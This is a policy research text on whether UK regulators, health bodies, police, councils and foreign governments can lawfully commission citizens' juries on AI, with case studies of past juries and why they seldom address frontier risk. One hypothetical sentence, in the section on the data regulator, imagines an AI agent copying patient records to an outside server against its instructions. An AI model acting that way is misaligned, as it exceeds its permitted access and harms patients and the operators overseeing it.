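The Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) as the UK's data protection regulator on 30 September 2026. A board now makes the decisions that one commissioner used to make, but the regulator's role, responsibilities and powers are the same, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

Article 57 of the UK version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), lists the regulator's tasks. The task closest to public deliberation is to promote public understanding of the "risks, rules, safeguards and rights in relation to processing", where processing means doing something with personal data. The regulator must also monitor new technologies, but only "insofar as they have an impact on the protection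 of personal data". The catch-all at the end of the list also covers only other tasks related to protecting personal data.

Section 115 of the Data Protection Act 2018 also lets the regulator publish opinions on its own initiative. According to the copy kept by Better Regulation, a legal information service, these opinions can be addressed to Parliament, the government, other institutions and the public, but they must again relate to the protection of personal data.

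*Article 57 Tasks*, as the EU adopted it, gives every national regulator in the EU the same duty to promote public understanding, and national law can add to it. Since 2016 the French regulator, the CNIL, has also had the task of leading reflection on the ethical and social questions that digital technology raises, and in 2017 it ran a public debate on algorithms and AI. A regulator with a task like this, which the British regulator lacks, could ask about loss of control without having to present it as a question about personal data.

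The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* gave the British regulator the principal objective of securing an appropriate level of protection for personal data and promoting public trust in its processing. The regulator must also consider innovation, competition, crime, children, and public and national security where relevant. The reference to national security gives it little room to address frontier risk, because the regulator has to consider national security only while carrying out its data protection functions. Open Rights Group's *DUA BILL*, a briefing from a British digital rights campaign, backed an amendment to remove these extra considerations, arguing that they competed with enforcement. The campaigners feared that the regulator would do less for data protection, not that it would gain a wider remit.

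The same Act changed the rules on automated decisions. People previously had a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Since February 2026 organisations have had more freedom to make such decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data. They must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Police forces have similar obligations when a decision harms someone. A force can set the safeguards aside for reasons such as protecting national security or an investigation, provided a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

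These rules depend on whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts. A citizens' jury could help them decide, and the regulator could easily justify paying for one, though the jury would still be considering present harms.

Article 35(9) of the GDPR also says that an organisation planning high-risk processing must, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives. The duty falls on the organisation that wants to use the data, such as a hospital or police force, and a survey or a meeting with a patients' group could satisfy it.

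The regulator's own duty is newer and comes closer to requiring a mini-public. Since August 2025, it has had to set up a panel to consider each statutory code of practice it prepares. The panel must include both experts and people likely to be affected by the code, or their representatives. The members discuss the code and write a report. If they submit it on time, the regulator must publish the report or a summary and explain why it rejected any recommended changes to the code. The regulator must also publish the members' names and its reasons for choosing them, and it may pay them.

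The panel has an unusually strong formal link to the regulator, which has a legal duty to reply. The regulator picks the members and some must be experts, so the panel isn't currently a mini-public, but nothing in the section prevents the regulator from choosing the affected members by lot. The panel always considers a code about personal data. Ministers can order codes on particular kinds of processing, which could include processing by AI, and can exempt those codes from the panel requirement.

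Some researchers would give mini-publics a larger role in data law. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose "consent assemblies" of randomly selected people who would decide, on behalf of everyone affected, whether an organisation may process data and on what conditions. One of their two hypothetical cases is training generative AI. The proposal addresses a real weakness of individual consent, since few people read consent notices and nobody can ask each passer-by about a camera in the street. If legislators adopted it, it would create a steady legal demand for mini-publics on data.

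### Health bodies

The National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient data in England, has a remit about as narrow as the regulator's. The 2018 Act that made the post statutory lets the Guardian publish guidance and give advice on processing health and adult social care data. Before publishing guidance, the Guardian must consult whoever they consider appropriate.

In 2021 the Guardian was a partner in three online juries on the sharing of health data during the pandemic. It took part because the public's views on the use of health and care data must be heard, according to *Citizens’ Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic*, a page from NIHR ARC-GM, the research body that commissioned the juries with its partners. The Guardian had a legal duty to consult, but no statute required a jury, and it could have met the duty by writing to doctors' and patients' organisations.

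Section 13Q of the National Health Service Act 2006 requires NHS England to involve the people who use its services in planning those services, and in proposals and decisions that would change what patients receive or how they receive it. Section 242 puts a similar duty on hospital trusts. Involvement can mean consulting people or simply giving them information. The NHS AI Lab's dialogue wouldn't obviously have changed any patient's care, so these duties probably didn't require it. They would be more likely to apply if a hospital wanted an AI system to take over part of a screening service.

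In March 2025 the government announced it would abolish NHS England and move its work into the Department of Health and Social Care. The future of the involvement duty depends on the terms of the transfer. The change would bring decisions about public dialogue closer to ministers, who have wider powers than a data regulator.

The 2006 Act requires the health secretary to take appropriate steps to protect the public in England from disease "or other dangers to health", and lists research among the possible steps. An AI system that helped someone make a dangerous pathogen would be such a danger. The department could therefore make a good legal case for a jury on mass-casualty misuse, a frontier risk. A jury on loss of control would be harder to justify, because the department would have to show a link to health that was more than a remote possibility.

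The MHRA, which regulates medical devices, is legally part of the health department. The job ministers have given it restricts it more than a lack of power does. It would have trouble explaining to the device makers whose fees help fund it why it had commissioned a citizens' jury on engineered pathogens, but the department could commission the same jury itself.

### Police and equality bodies

Every police area in England and Wales must have arrangements for obtaining local people's views on "matters concerning the policing of the area". The duty dates from 1984 and is now in section 96 of the Police Act 1996. In most areas an elected police and crime commissioner makes the arrangements, but the government announced in November 2025 that it plans to abolish these posts in 2028. Chief constables must separately seek the views of people in each neighbourhood on crime and disorder.

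A jury on live facial recognition would fit this duty well. One on criminals' use of the most capable AI models might fit too, if it asked how the local force should respond. But the duty leaves the method open, and forces can meet it with surveys and public meetings. It has existed for four decades, yet the count of AI mini-publics includes none commissioned by a police force, so a legal duty to hear the public evidently isn't enough to produce one.

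The public sector equality duty probably has more influence on what these deliberations discuss. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies, including police forces, councils and health bodies, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. It does not expressly require them to consult. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the duty because the force had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex.

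After that ruling, any public body that buys an AI system has a legal reason to ask about bias. A jury that discusses bias can help show that the body took the issue seriously, whatever the jury's main subject is. Hospitals and councils have no comparable duty to consider loss of control, so their lawyers have no reason to suggest adding it to the agenda.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law in Britain, can pay for research and education on both equality and human rights, which include the right to life. It could argue that this covers AI systems capable of killing many people. The argument is untested, and a cautious chief executive might prefer a study of discrimination in recruitment, but it is stronger than any a data regulator could make.

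### Cities and counties

English councils once had to tie their spending to a specific function. In 1991 the House of Lords ruled that a London borough had no power to trade in interest-rate swaps, because the trading was not incidental to any of its functions. The Localism Act 2011 now lets an English council do anything that an individual generally may do, even if it doesn't benefit the area, unless other legislation prevents it.

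An English council could therefore commission a jury on loss of control of AI. It would still have a duty to local taxpayers to spend their money prudently, and a duty to seek continuous improvement in its services, which includes consulting taxpayers and service users on how to improve them. A council that was closing libraries would struggle to defend the expense, but that difficulty is political and financial, and a richer council might accept it.

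Snohomish County, whose assembly discussed the county administration's use of AI, is subject to different rules. Washington State's constitution lets counties make local regulations that don't conflict with general state law. It also forbids them to give away public money, except to support the poor and infirm. Paying a contractor to run an assembly isn't a gift, since the county gets a report in return, but the county would be wise to identify a public purpose of its own.

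The administration's own use of AI is about the easiest purpose for a county to justify, and a question about frontier risk would be harder. The county might have been able to justify one through emergency planning, which Washington requires of local governments, by asking residents how they would want it to prepare for an AI-enabled attack. Nothing suggests that the county considered this and decided it was unlawful.

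### Could the data regulator pay for a jury on loss of control?

If the Information Commission wanted to convene a jury on what the UK should do about AI systems that people may be unable to correct or switch off, its lawyers would have to consider whether the jury served one of the Commission's purposes, whether the Commission had the power to pay for it, and whether it was a sensible use of money.

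The purpose is the main obstacle. Article 57 covers the risks of processing personal data, and a system could escape human control without raising a question about anyone's data. The limits in Article 57 would mean very little if the Commission argued that any risk from the most capable models relates to the protection of personal data because they learn from it. By the same reasoning, the Commission could fund a jury on almost anything a computer does.

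A narrower question would pass, such as what hospitals should have to do before they give AI agents access to patient records. An agent that copied those records to an outside server against its instructions would be out of its operator's control, and it would also have caused a data breach. The Commission could put this question to a jury, which would let jurors discuss some of the behaviour behind the worry about loss of control, but only on a small scale and only where personal data was at stake.

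The power to pay for a jury raises fewer problems. The ICO jointly commissioned two in 2019, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, each with 18 members. The ICO's *Project explAIn* sets out their basis. The government had asked the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to write guidance on explaining AI decisions. The project linked that request to several parts of the GDPR, including the rules on automated decisions and on telling people about the logic behind them. The guidance was also meant to promote good practice beyond what the law requires. So the regulator has some freedom to explore what organisations ought to do, as long as the subject is the use of people's data.

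A jury with a mixed agenda would raise a question the courts faced in 1905, which was whether a public body can use a power granted for one purpose to serve another as well. Westminster's council had the power to build public lavatories under a street, and it built them with a subway that pedestrians could also use to cross. A railway company objected that the council had really wanted the subway. The House of Lords found for the council because the lavatories were the main object. By analogy, a jury on AI agents and patient records could probably lawfully include one session on loss of control, but probably could not spend four days on loss of control and only one on records.

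Organisations that process personal data pay the regulator an annual fee, and these fees fund most of its data protection work. Under the old rules in *Schedule 12 The Information Commissioner* (2018), ministers could add money provided by Parliament. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that schedule, but the regulator's functions carried over, and money from either source must be spent on them.

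The Treasury's handbook, *Managing Public Money*, requires the official in charge of a public body's spending to answer for, among other things, its regularity, which includes having legal authority, and its value for money. Value for money is a judgement about whether the spending is worth it compared with the alternatives, including doing nothing. Spending on a jury could be regular and still look like poor value, because the Commission can't act on most of what the jury might recommend. The Commission can fine a company for mishandling personal data, but it can't stop the company training a dangerous model that uses data lawfully.

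The Commission is also in a poor position to experiment. According to Open Rights Group's *Reset the ICO*, the Commission's predecessor took regulatory action in only one of 25,582 cases that people brought to it in 2024. That figure comes from a campaign for tougher enforcement and leaves out whatever the regulator settled informally, but critics of unusual spending could easily quote it. On 26 November 2026 the government announced an independent review of the Commission's culture, accountability and governance (*Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched*, 2026).

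The table gives the likely position for four possible questions.

| Question for the jury | Within the purpose? | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| How should organisations explain AI decisions about individuals? | Yes | Lawful and easy to justify |
| What should hospitals do before AI agents may handle patient records? | Yes | Lawful, and easy to justify if guidance is due |
| The same, with one session on losing control of AI in general | Mostly | Probably lawful, but the extra session is hard to justify |
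| Should governments stop companies building AI that people may be unable to switch off? | No | Probably unlawful |

Only the last question is likely to be forbidden, and even then the practical risk is modest. Few people would have a reason to go to court, and a claimant would normally have to do so within three months. The auditor is more likely to object, since public audits check whether spending had legal authority. A careful finance director would probably stop the project before a claimant or the auditor became involved.

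Bodies can get around this limit by commissioning a jury jointly. The 2019 juries contributed to both the ICO's guidance and a health research centre's study of public attitudes to AI. Similarly, the Commission could pay for the part of a jury that dealt with personal data, and an AI security institute or another body with a remit covering frontier AI could pay for the rest.

### How much of the subject the law decides

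The law almost determines the subject of the deliberations that the data regulator and the National Data Guardian can commission, though each can choose among many questions within it. It gives the health department, the human rights regulator and English councils a much wider choice. Privacy and bias are the easy subjects for nearly all of these bodies to choose, because an official who proposes either can point to an existing duty.

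This effect is weaker than the legal explanation requires. Among the public authorities in the count, only the ICO's remit clearly excluded a general question about frontier risk. The NHS AI Lab, for instance, belonged to a health service whose ministers had wider powers. Charity law holds universities and charities to their stated purposes, but a jury on loss of control could easily count as research or education.

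## What commissioners said they wanted: documents from regulators, health services and local government

Most regulators, health bodies and local authorities that have held deliberations on AI or data had a decision to make and asked the public a question that would help them make it. Their documents are good evidence of this, because a commissioner has to tell its contractor and participants what the exercise is for. The documents are much weaker evidence of what a commissioner considered and dropped, since a final report normally includes the agreed question but not the earlier drafts. No published document appears to record a commissioner turning down a question about frontier risk, but in two cases participants wanted to discuss more than the question allowed.

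### The 2019 juries on explaining AI decisions

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) commissioned its two juries to help it write guidance on explaining AI decisions. In October 2017, Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti published an independent review of how to grow the British AI industry, which recommended that the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute develop a framework for explaining such decisions. The government gave the two bodies the job in April 2018. The job went to the ICO because of its remit as a regulator, but ministers created it because they wanted more organisations to use AI.

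The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* says the ICO chose juries over surveys and focus groups, which would have been quicker, because it thought AI decisions were too complex for those methods. It commissioned the juries with a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester, which was already studying what people thought of AI in health care. The Turing Institute worked on the guidance.

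Citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester, each with 18 members, met for five days in February 2019 to answer the question of whether an AI system should explain its decisions if doing so makes them less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes how they answered. The commissioners hired Citizens' Juries c.i.c., a social enterprise, which worked with the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed the citizens' jury in the 1970s.

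Most jurors had answered an advertisement on a job website, and each received £500 plus £25 for expenses. The recruiters matched them to the census and, as far as they could, to a national survey on fully automated decisions. Of the 36 jurors, 23 had said they were uncomfortable with more decisions being made without human intervention as the technology improved.

On the first two days, jurors heard from four experts. One explained the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, another covered the law, and the other two argued opposite sides. Jurors then spent two days on four scenarios: a hospital using AI to diagnose strokes, a company using it to shortlist job applicants, an AI system matching donated kidneys to patients, and a police force using AI to select offenders for a rehabilitation programme as an alternative to prosecution.

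In every scenario, the organisation could choose one of three imaginary systems:

- System A was right 75% of the time and explained its decisions fully.
- System B was right 85% of the time and gave a partial explanation.
- System C was right 95% of the time and gave no explanation.

The table combines the votes of the two juries. Each row is out of 36.

| Scenario | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C | Thought an explanation very or fairly important |
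|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Job applications | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Selecting offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

Jurors wanted the most accurate system where a mistake could kill someone. They also thought a patient could do little with an explanation of a stroke diagnosis, while a rejected job applicant could use one to challenge the decision or do better next time. They worried more about bias in recruitment and policing than in health care. The two juries voted similarly except on job applications, where 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose System B and the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems.

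On the last day, jurors answered some general questions. No juror concluded that organisations should explain AI decisions in every context, and only one wanted an explanation where a human decision-maker wouldn't normally give one.

The ICO published this result even though it was awkward for a regulator about to publish guidance on explanation. This suggests that commissioners don't only ask questions with comfortable answers, although the ICO also listed several faults in its own design. It accepted that it had arguably overemphasised accuracy and left out information about how robust the systems were. Some experts consider the trade-off false, because there are ways to explain even very accurate systems.

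The ICO also took the findings to three roundtables, mostly with people from private companies. Some doubted that jurors would have voted the same way if the scenarios had asked them to imagine receiving a wrong diagnosis. The choice of witnesses may have mattered too. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that witnesses for the health scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, while those for the other two scenarios worked in recruitment and criminal justice. The large majorities for System C therefore depend partly on how the organisers presented the choice.

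The guidance that followed shows some influence from the juries. The ICO concluded that no single approach to explanation would suit every case, and proposed a list of explanation types for organisations to choose from. It didn't accept that people who preferred System C would be happy with no explanation, and suggested that they might want to know how the system had been checked for safety. According to van der Veer and colleagues, the ICO's final guidance was that organisations should be transparent and accountable, consider the context and reflect on the system's effects. The advice about context fits the juries' votes best, but roundtable participants had also stressed context.

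Van der Veer and colleagues went further than the regulator, arguing that a general right to an explanation might not be in citizens' best interests and that policymakers should set different rules for different fields. The ICO could less easily agree, because the law it enforced already required organisations to give people some information about the logic of automated decisions.

The juries also show unusually clearly how commissioners influence an agenda. Both commissioners helped develop the four scenarios, two of which were about health. A data protection regulator alone would have had little reason to spend half the time on hospitals, so the research centre's interests probably account for the balance. The scenarios did not include the option of leaving the decision to a person. One of the general questions on the last day was what else could build confidence in AI decisions, which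 assumes that more confidence would be good. These instructions let jurors say a great deal about how to use AI but gave them no obvious place to say that an organisation shouldn't use it.

### The regulator's neurotechnology jury

Seven years later the ICO was preparing guidance on neurotechnology, devices that record signals from the brain and nervous system or send signals to them. Companies had started to sell such devices for wellbeing, work and education, and were unsure how data protection law applied. In February 2026 the ICO commissioned a jury from Nesta, a British innovation foundation. The jury falls outside the count of AI mini-publics because AI was not its main subject, but it shows how the ICO approached another new technology.

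Nesta's *A citizens' jury exploring public views on neurotechnology and neurodata* describes three online sessions with 20 people over two weeks in March. The overarching question was how people can gain as much as possible from neurotechnology and still keep its dangers under control. The agenda was narrower than this question suggests, covering current and near-term commercial uses and the safeguards needed against harm from breaches of data protection rights.

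Jurors were comfortable with devices that helped people sleep or stopped tired drivers from having accidents. They opposed devices that let employers or schools monitor concentration. When asked to select up to three things that mattered most for trustworthy neurotechnology, 13 of the 20 selected freedom of choice and 12 selected control over their data. In a later exercise, 19 jurors each divided ten points among six safeguards. They gave the most points to the three that regulators or lawmakers would put in place, and fewer to those that depended on companies. Most opposed a blanket ban.

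Some jurors' concerns had little to do with data protection. They feared that a criminal could hack a device that sends signals to the brain and use it to control someone's actions. Others wondered whether the technology would make people less skilled, widen social divisions or threaten something essential about being human. Nesta reported that these conversations "ranged well beyond the ICO's remit" and recommended a larger public discussion. Contractors rarely state so plainly that the commissioner's remit limited what a jury could cover. The jurors could raise the wider issues, and Nesta recorded them, but the sessions left no time to work through them.

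The funding also helps to distinguish the commissioner's role from the funder's. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology provided the money through a fund for regulators. Its responsibilities are far wider than the ICO's, but the discussion followed the ICO's. The department presumably expected a regulator's question, because it had chosen to fund regulators' projects.

The ICO said it would hold a workshop with industry and then issue formal guidance. Its successor, the Information Commission, has inherited that work.

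### Why a health service needs people to trust it with data

Public trust affects how much data the National Health Service (NHS) has. Patients in England can opt out of letting the NHS use their confidential records for research and planning. If many do, the data becomes less complete. If some groups opt out more than others, it also becomes less representative, and an AI system trained on it may work badly for the people who are missing. General practitioners hold many of the most useful records and can resist a scheme their patients dislike.

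Care.data, a plan to collect GP records in a national database, met opposition from patients and doctors, and the government closed it in 2016. The health service tried again in 2021 with General Practice Data for Planning and Research. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *The rule of trust* (2022) reports that by July 2021 officials were considering pausing the scheme because the public was uneasy about its governance. More than a million people had opted out in a single month, and the government postponed the scheme indefinitely.

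The Jefferson Center's *Health Record Privacy in the UK* describes an earlier exercise in which 34 jurors considered who should have access to patient records. Many changed their minds over three days, and by the end more of them supported wider sharing. A health service that needs records would find that result attractive, which is a reason to read health bodies' enthusiasm for juries with some care.

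Health services have no similar reason to focus on frontier risk. No hospital has reported losing access to records because patients fear that people may lose control of advanced AI. The practical need for patients' trust explains the attention to privacy better than the statutes do, because the law gives health ministers much wider powers than they have used.

### Foundations of Fairness and the pandemic juries

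The 2020 *Foundations of Fairness* project was about deals between NHS bodies and outside organisations that want patient data, including companies that develop AI. Understanding Patient Data, a programme that explained to the public how health records are used, commissioned the research with NHS England, and the Ada Lovelace Institute worked with them. The government had published guiding principles for such deals in 2019 but still had to work out the details.

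Three citizens' juries considered what would make a partnership between the NHS and organisations that use its data fair. Jurors could accept companies using the data if the aim was to improve health for everyone, and they wanted the NHS to be open about the terms. In a survey for the same project, about three-quarters of respondents thought the public should be involved in decisions about how the NHS uses data. Later government policy also favours fair terms and openness, but the juries' effect on it is hard to isolate because the 2019 principles, which came before the juries reported, already favoured both.

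The question of what makes a partnership fair also assumed that there would be partnerships, just as the NHS AI Lab's later question about how it should grant access to data assumed that it would grant access. The King's Fund (2020), a health policy charity, recommended deliberation as a way to reach a shared understanding of what counts as fair value for the NHS and the public.

The three pandemic juries were held because temporary powers to share patient data were running out. The government had issued notices during the COVID-19 emergency that gave health bodies these extra legal powers, and the future of several projects started under them had to be decided. According to a presentation by NIHR ARC Greater Manchester, the research collaboration that led the work, the juries considered what should happen to three projects and who should decide. One added information to the summary record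 that clinicians can see. Another, OpenSAFELY, let researchers analyse GP records, and the third was a national store of COVID-19 data.

Each jury had 18 members, who received £60 a day. The three juries met between March and May 2021, one for Greater Manchester, one for Sussex and one for the whole of England. The research collaboration paid for two. The National Data Guardian shared the cost of the third with NHSX, the unit then in charge of the health service's digital policy. Citizens' Juries c.i.c. and the Jefferson Center ran all three, as they had the juries on explanation.

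The commissioners and their partners put the results to several uses:

- Health Innovation Manchester, which hosts the research collaboration, planned to use them in public awareness campaigns connected with the local shared care record.
- People at a follow-up workshop compared the findings with NHSX's draft data strategy. Notes from NIHR ARC Greater Manchester record a feeling that the draft said little "beyond the obvious" about improving care, and a wish for a firmer commitment to telling people how the health service shares their data.
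- The National Data Guardian's annual report for 2021–22 recommended that an independent body of experts and lay people, and not politicians, should decide on data sharing. Computing's *Experts, not MPs, should assess NHS data sharing* links this advice to the juries.

The Guardian's advice is the most significant of these effects because it would have moved power away from ministers, whose own digital unit had helped pay for the juries. But the Guardian can only advise, and ministers kept their powers. The projects had been running for about a year before any juror heard of them, so the juries could influence whether they continued but not whether they started.

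*The power and promise of transparency* (Laverty et al., 2024), which draws on the same juries, notes that reviews of earlier research found remarkably consistent public concern about transparency, consent and security. It suggests that people in different cultures hold stable beliefs about how others should treat their health data. If that is right, people would talk about privacy whoever commissioned the discussion, which challenges the claim about commissioners. However, the studies behind those reviews were all about sharing health data. They show what people worry about when the subject is data, but not whether the same people would choose data as the most important subject in AI.

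### Snohomish County's assembly

Snohomish County, in Washington State, was deciding how its administration should use AI. Reporters had obtained public records showing that officials in nearby cities used ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. Nate Nehring, a county council member, read their stories and sponsored a resolution supporting a civic assembly. He thought AI might make government more efficient but was wary of the risks, and told the reporters that knowing what the public expected would help an elected official. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives a full account of what followed.

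The assembly's question changed slightly between announcements. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* said that members would consider how the county should use AI to make services more effective and efficient, which assumes that AI can do this. The League's later *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* asked how local government should use AI. Some members didn't want the county to use it at all. One of them, Hillary Moralez, had hoped to "basically just stop everything" but came to see that this was not an option.

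Civic Genius, a nonprofit, ran the assembly over three weekends in May and June 2026. The number of participants is unclear. The organisers said 40 residents began work on 2 May, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* also gives 40, but reporters who attended the sessions counted 29. New America says participants worked more than 1,000 hours in total. At about 40 hours each, 29 people would have worked 1,160 hours and 40 people 1,600, so the lower figure is probably closer to the number who stayed throughout.

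In addition to the county's funding, Civic Genius offered each member $500, according to Barrett and Greene, who write about state and local government. The National Civic League, which promotes citizen participation, supported the project, and FIDE North America was to advise on the design and evaluate the process.

Members heard from academics, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway. They also studied a list of the AI tools the county already used, which included licence plate cameras and software that suggests questions to emergency call handlers. Several were annoyed to find so many. The county executive had kept all county employees away to protect the assembly's independence, though Nehring would have preferred them to attend. Their absence makes it less likely that officials steered the discussion, but it also meant that members could not question the people they were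 writing rules for.

A proposal needed 80% support to pass. Members approved 35 of more than 50, including these:

- People should always make the final decisions.
- Staff should disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails.
- Residents should have legal recourse if the county leaks their data.
- The county should set up an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees.

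A proposal that the county use AI to help employees and not to replace whole departments or types of job narrowly failed, with 79% support.

Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, wanted more time on the environmental effects of data centres and complained that facilitators kept steering members back to the assigned subject. In *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026), Jillian Youngblood, the director of Civic Genius, said that the organisers had to stay focused on the specific question on which they wanted to guide the council, and that facilitators had to concentrate on what the county controls directly. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to print them in an appendix.

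The county's powers can't fully explain the limit on what the assembly could consider. In June, while the assembly was finishing its work, the same county council approved an emergency pause of at least six months on data centre development (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). The county had some power over data centres, and the assembly could have helped with the permanent rules the council would soon need. Members did discuss data centres, and even acted out a tense public meeting about one, but the question they had to answer was about the county's own use of AI. The organisers held them to that question, which was narrower than the county's powers.

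Assembly members presented their report to the council on 8 July. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that Jared Mead, who had co-sponsored the resolution, expected the council to adopt some of the proposals and amend others, and said it would be a disappointment if they were simply filed away. There is no sign yet that the council has turned any of them into law.

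### Patient data and facial recognition in London

OneLondon, a partnership of London's health and care organisations, was preparing to link health records across the city and needed rules that patients would accept. In early 2020 it brought together about 100 residents to decide what they expected of anyone who used the data. The participants spent two weekends deliberating and made policy recommendations on behalf of Londoners, according to OneLondon's *Public deliberation in the use of health and care data*. The deliberation's partners included Understanding Patient Data, The King's Fund and the polling company Ipsos MORI.

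City government took part through London's chief digital officer, Theo Blackwell, who sat on an expert panel at the event. But the health service had the decision to make, and the question was framed around it. Montpellier's metropolitan authority had no single system to approve when it asked residents what kind of AI should serve them and the area. The answers were more varied but still about local matters. Local governments can evidently ask open questions, but neither Montpellier nor Snohomish asked about frontier risk.

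The police case is a consultation, not a mini-public. In 2018 the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent advisory group, began examining the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. The force had to decide whether to keep using the technology after the trials. The panel based its advice partly on a survey of more than 1,000 Londoners, 57% of whom found police use of the technology acceptable.

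In May 2019 the panel recommended that the force go ahead only if it met five conditions, and in January 2020 the force announced that it would begin regular use. The survey gave people no time to hear evidence or talk to one another, but it did ask whether the use was acceptable at all, which the ICO's scenarios that same year did not. A commissioner that is willing to hear the answer can ask the public this question quite cheaply.

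### Looking for a rejected question

No known draft shows that someone crossed out a question about frontier risk. Such a draft would be the strongest evidence that commissioners keep the subject off the agenda. The closest examples are the environmental proposals in Snohomish and the wider worries of the neurotechnology jurors. In both cases, participants raised the extra subject after the commissioner had set the question, and the organisers published it in an appendix or in a section on further research. Neither subject was frontier risk, although the jurors' fear of a stranger controlling a person through a brain device has something in common with it.

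It is quite possible that nobody ever proposed such a question. In 2019 few officials in data protection or health would have thought of loss of control as a matter for their organisation, and a specialist contractor would have had little reason to suggest it. The contractors and advisers also overlap a good deal:

- Citizens' Juries c.i.c. and the Jefferson Center ran both the explanation juries and the pandemic juries.
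- Natalie Banner, the first witness in the NHS AI Lab's dialogue, had sat on the OneLondon panel.
- Reema Patel facilitated a group at the workshop on the pandemic juries, and later helped to run discussions for the neurotechnology jury.

Commissioners hire these people because they know a lot about data. A commissioner that wanted a jury on frontier AI risk would need different witnesses, and perhaps different advisers.

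Invitations to tender, minutes of oversight groups and emails between commissioners and contractors would show more about what commissioners wanted than the final reports. In Britain, freedom of information law covers the data protection regulator, NHS bodies, councils, police forces and most universities, but not charities such as Nesta. The reporters whose stories prompted the Snohomish assembly used Washington State's public records law to obtain thousands of pages of officials' conversations with ChatGPT. Anyone could use the same law to request the county's correspondence about the assembly's question.

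## What mini-publics discussed when the sponsor had a different remit

Mini-publics whose commissioners had no remit for data, health or policing discussed a wider range of subjects, including deepfakes, foreign monopolies and the labelling of human-made work. Few discussed anything close to frontier risk. A regulator's remit may help explain why its juries talk about data, but it can't be the main reason AI mini-publics in general leave out loss of control.

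The comparison covers six exercises. A government, two universities, a charity, a company and a research institute with a security mission commissioned them.

### Two open agendas

Belgium convened a citizens' panel on AI in the first half of 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, where national ministers negotiate EU law. A national government has about as wide a remit as any public body. The Belgian government wanted help shaping a European vision for AI and had no particular decision for the panel to inform. According to Democracy Technologies, a news site about digital participation, the organisers left the scope open so that participants could raise whatever they thought important.

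The organisers invited 16,200 people, and more than 1,000 registered interest. From these they selected 60 to represent the population, though they gave a third of the places to people aged 16 to 24. The panel met for three weekends between February and April. During the first, members chose six areas: the environment, defence and security, health, the EU's place in the world, work and education, and democracy and media.

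Defence and security was an obvious topic under which the Belgian panel could discuss weapons or loss of control, but its members chose not to go far into it. In *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, Tim Davies of Connected by Data recalls one member explaining at the launch of the findings that this was partly "because as citizens we are against war". The panel did ask for basic rules on the use of AI in armed conflict, as one item in a message about global ethics.

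The members mostly avoided the subject because they found it distasteful, not because of the presidency's remit. They had the freedom and time to discuss it, and even a heading for it. A witness might have changed their minds by distinguishing the conduct of wars from the prevention of terrorist attacks or accidents. People who design assemblies seem less reluctant. At a workshop on a possible global citizens' assembly, held the day before the launch, one group chose lethal autonomous weapons as its subject.

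Most of the panel's nine messages were about topics other than privacy and bias. Members feared that monopolies outside the EU threatened Europe's economic position. They were surprised that the EU's AI Act treated deepfakes as low risk and wanted lawmakers to class them as high risk. They also asked for global agreement on the climate impact of AI and on leaving nobody behind in the transition. An EU presidency had asked the panel for a European vision, which may have led members to focus on European competitiveness even though the presidency didn't set the topics.

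The panel came too late to change the AI Act, because its first weekend was only a few weeks before the European Parliament's final debate. Some critics regard EU citizens' panels as public relations, and one organiser, Maarten Demarsin, said it would be an amazing success if policymakers even considered the findings in their strategic agenda on AI. But a sponsor can more easily let members choose what to discuss when it doesn't need a particular answer.

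The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 also chose its own issues. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva and shared the cost with a private foundation, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. Demoscan, an association that specialises in selecting participants by lot, designed and ran the four-day event.

This assembly is especially useful because the organisers first asked the public what worried them. They wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses, received 734 replies, and drew the 40 members from the respondents who volunteered. The table pairs the survey answers published by the EPFL AI Center with the closest of the assembly's 20 proposals.

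| Possible problem | Very or extremely concerned | Closest proposal from the assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses such as hacking | 81% | A federal task force against cybercrime |
| Difficulty telling real information from AI-generated content | 77% | A label that certifies human-made work |
| Loss of privacy | 65% | Courses on data protection and avoiding scams |
| AI too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | None |
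| Job losses | 59% | A tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% | An independent body to audit ethical compliance |

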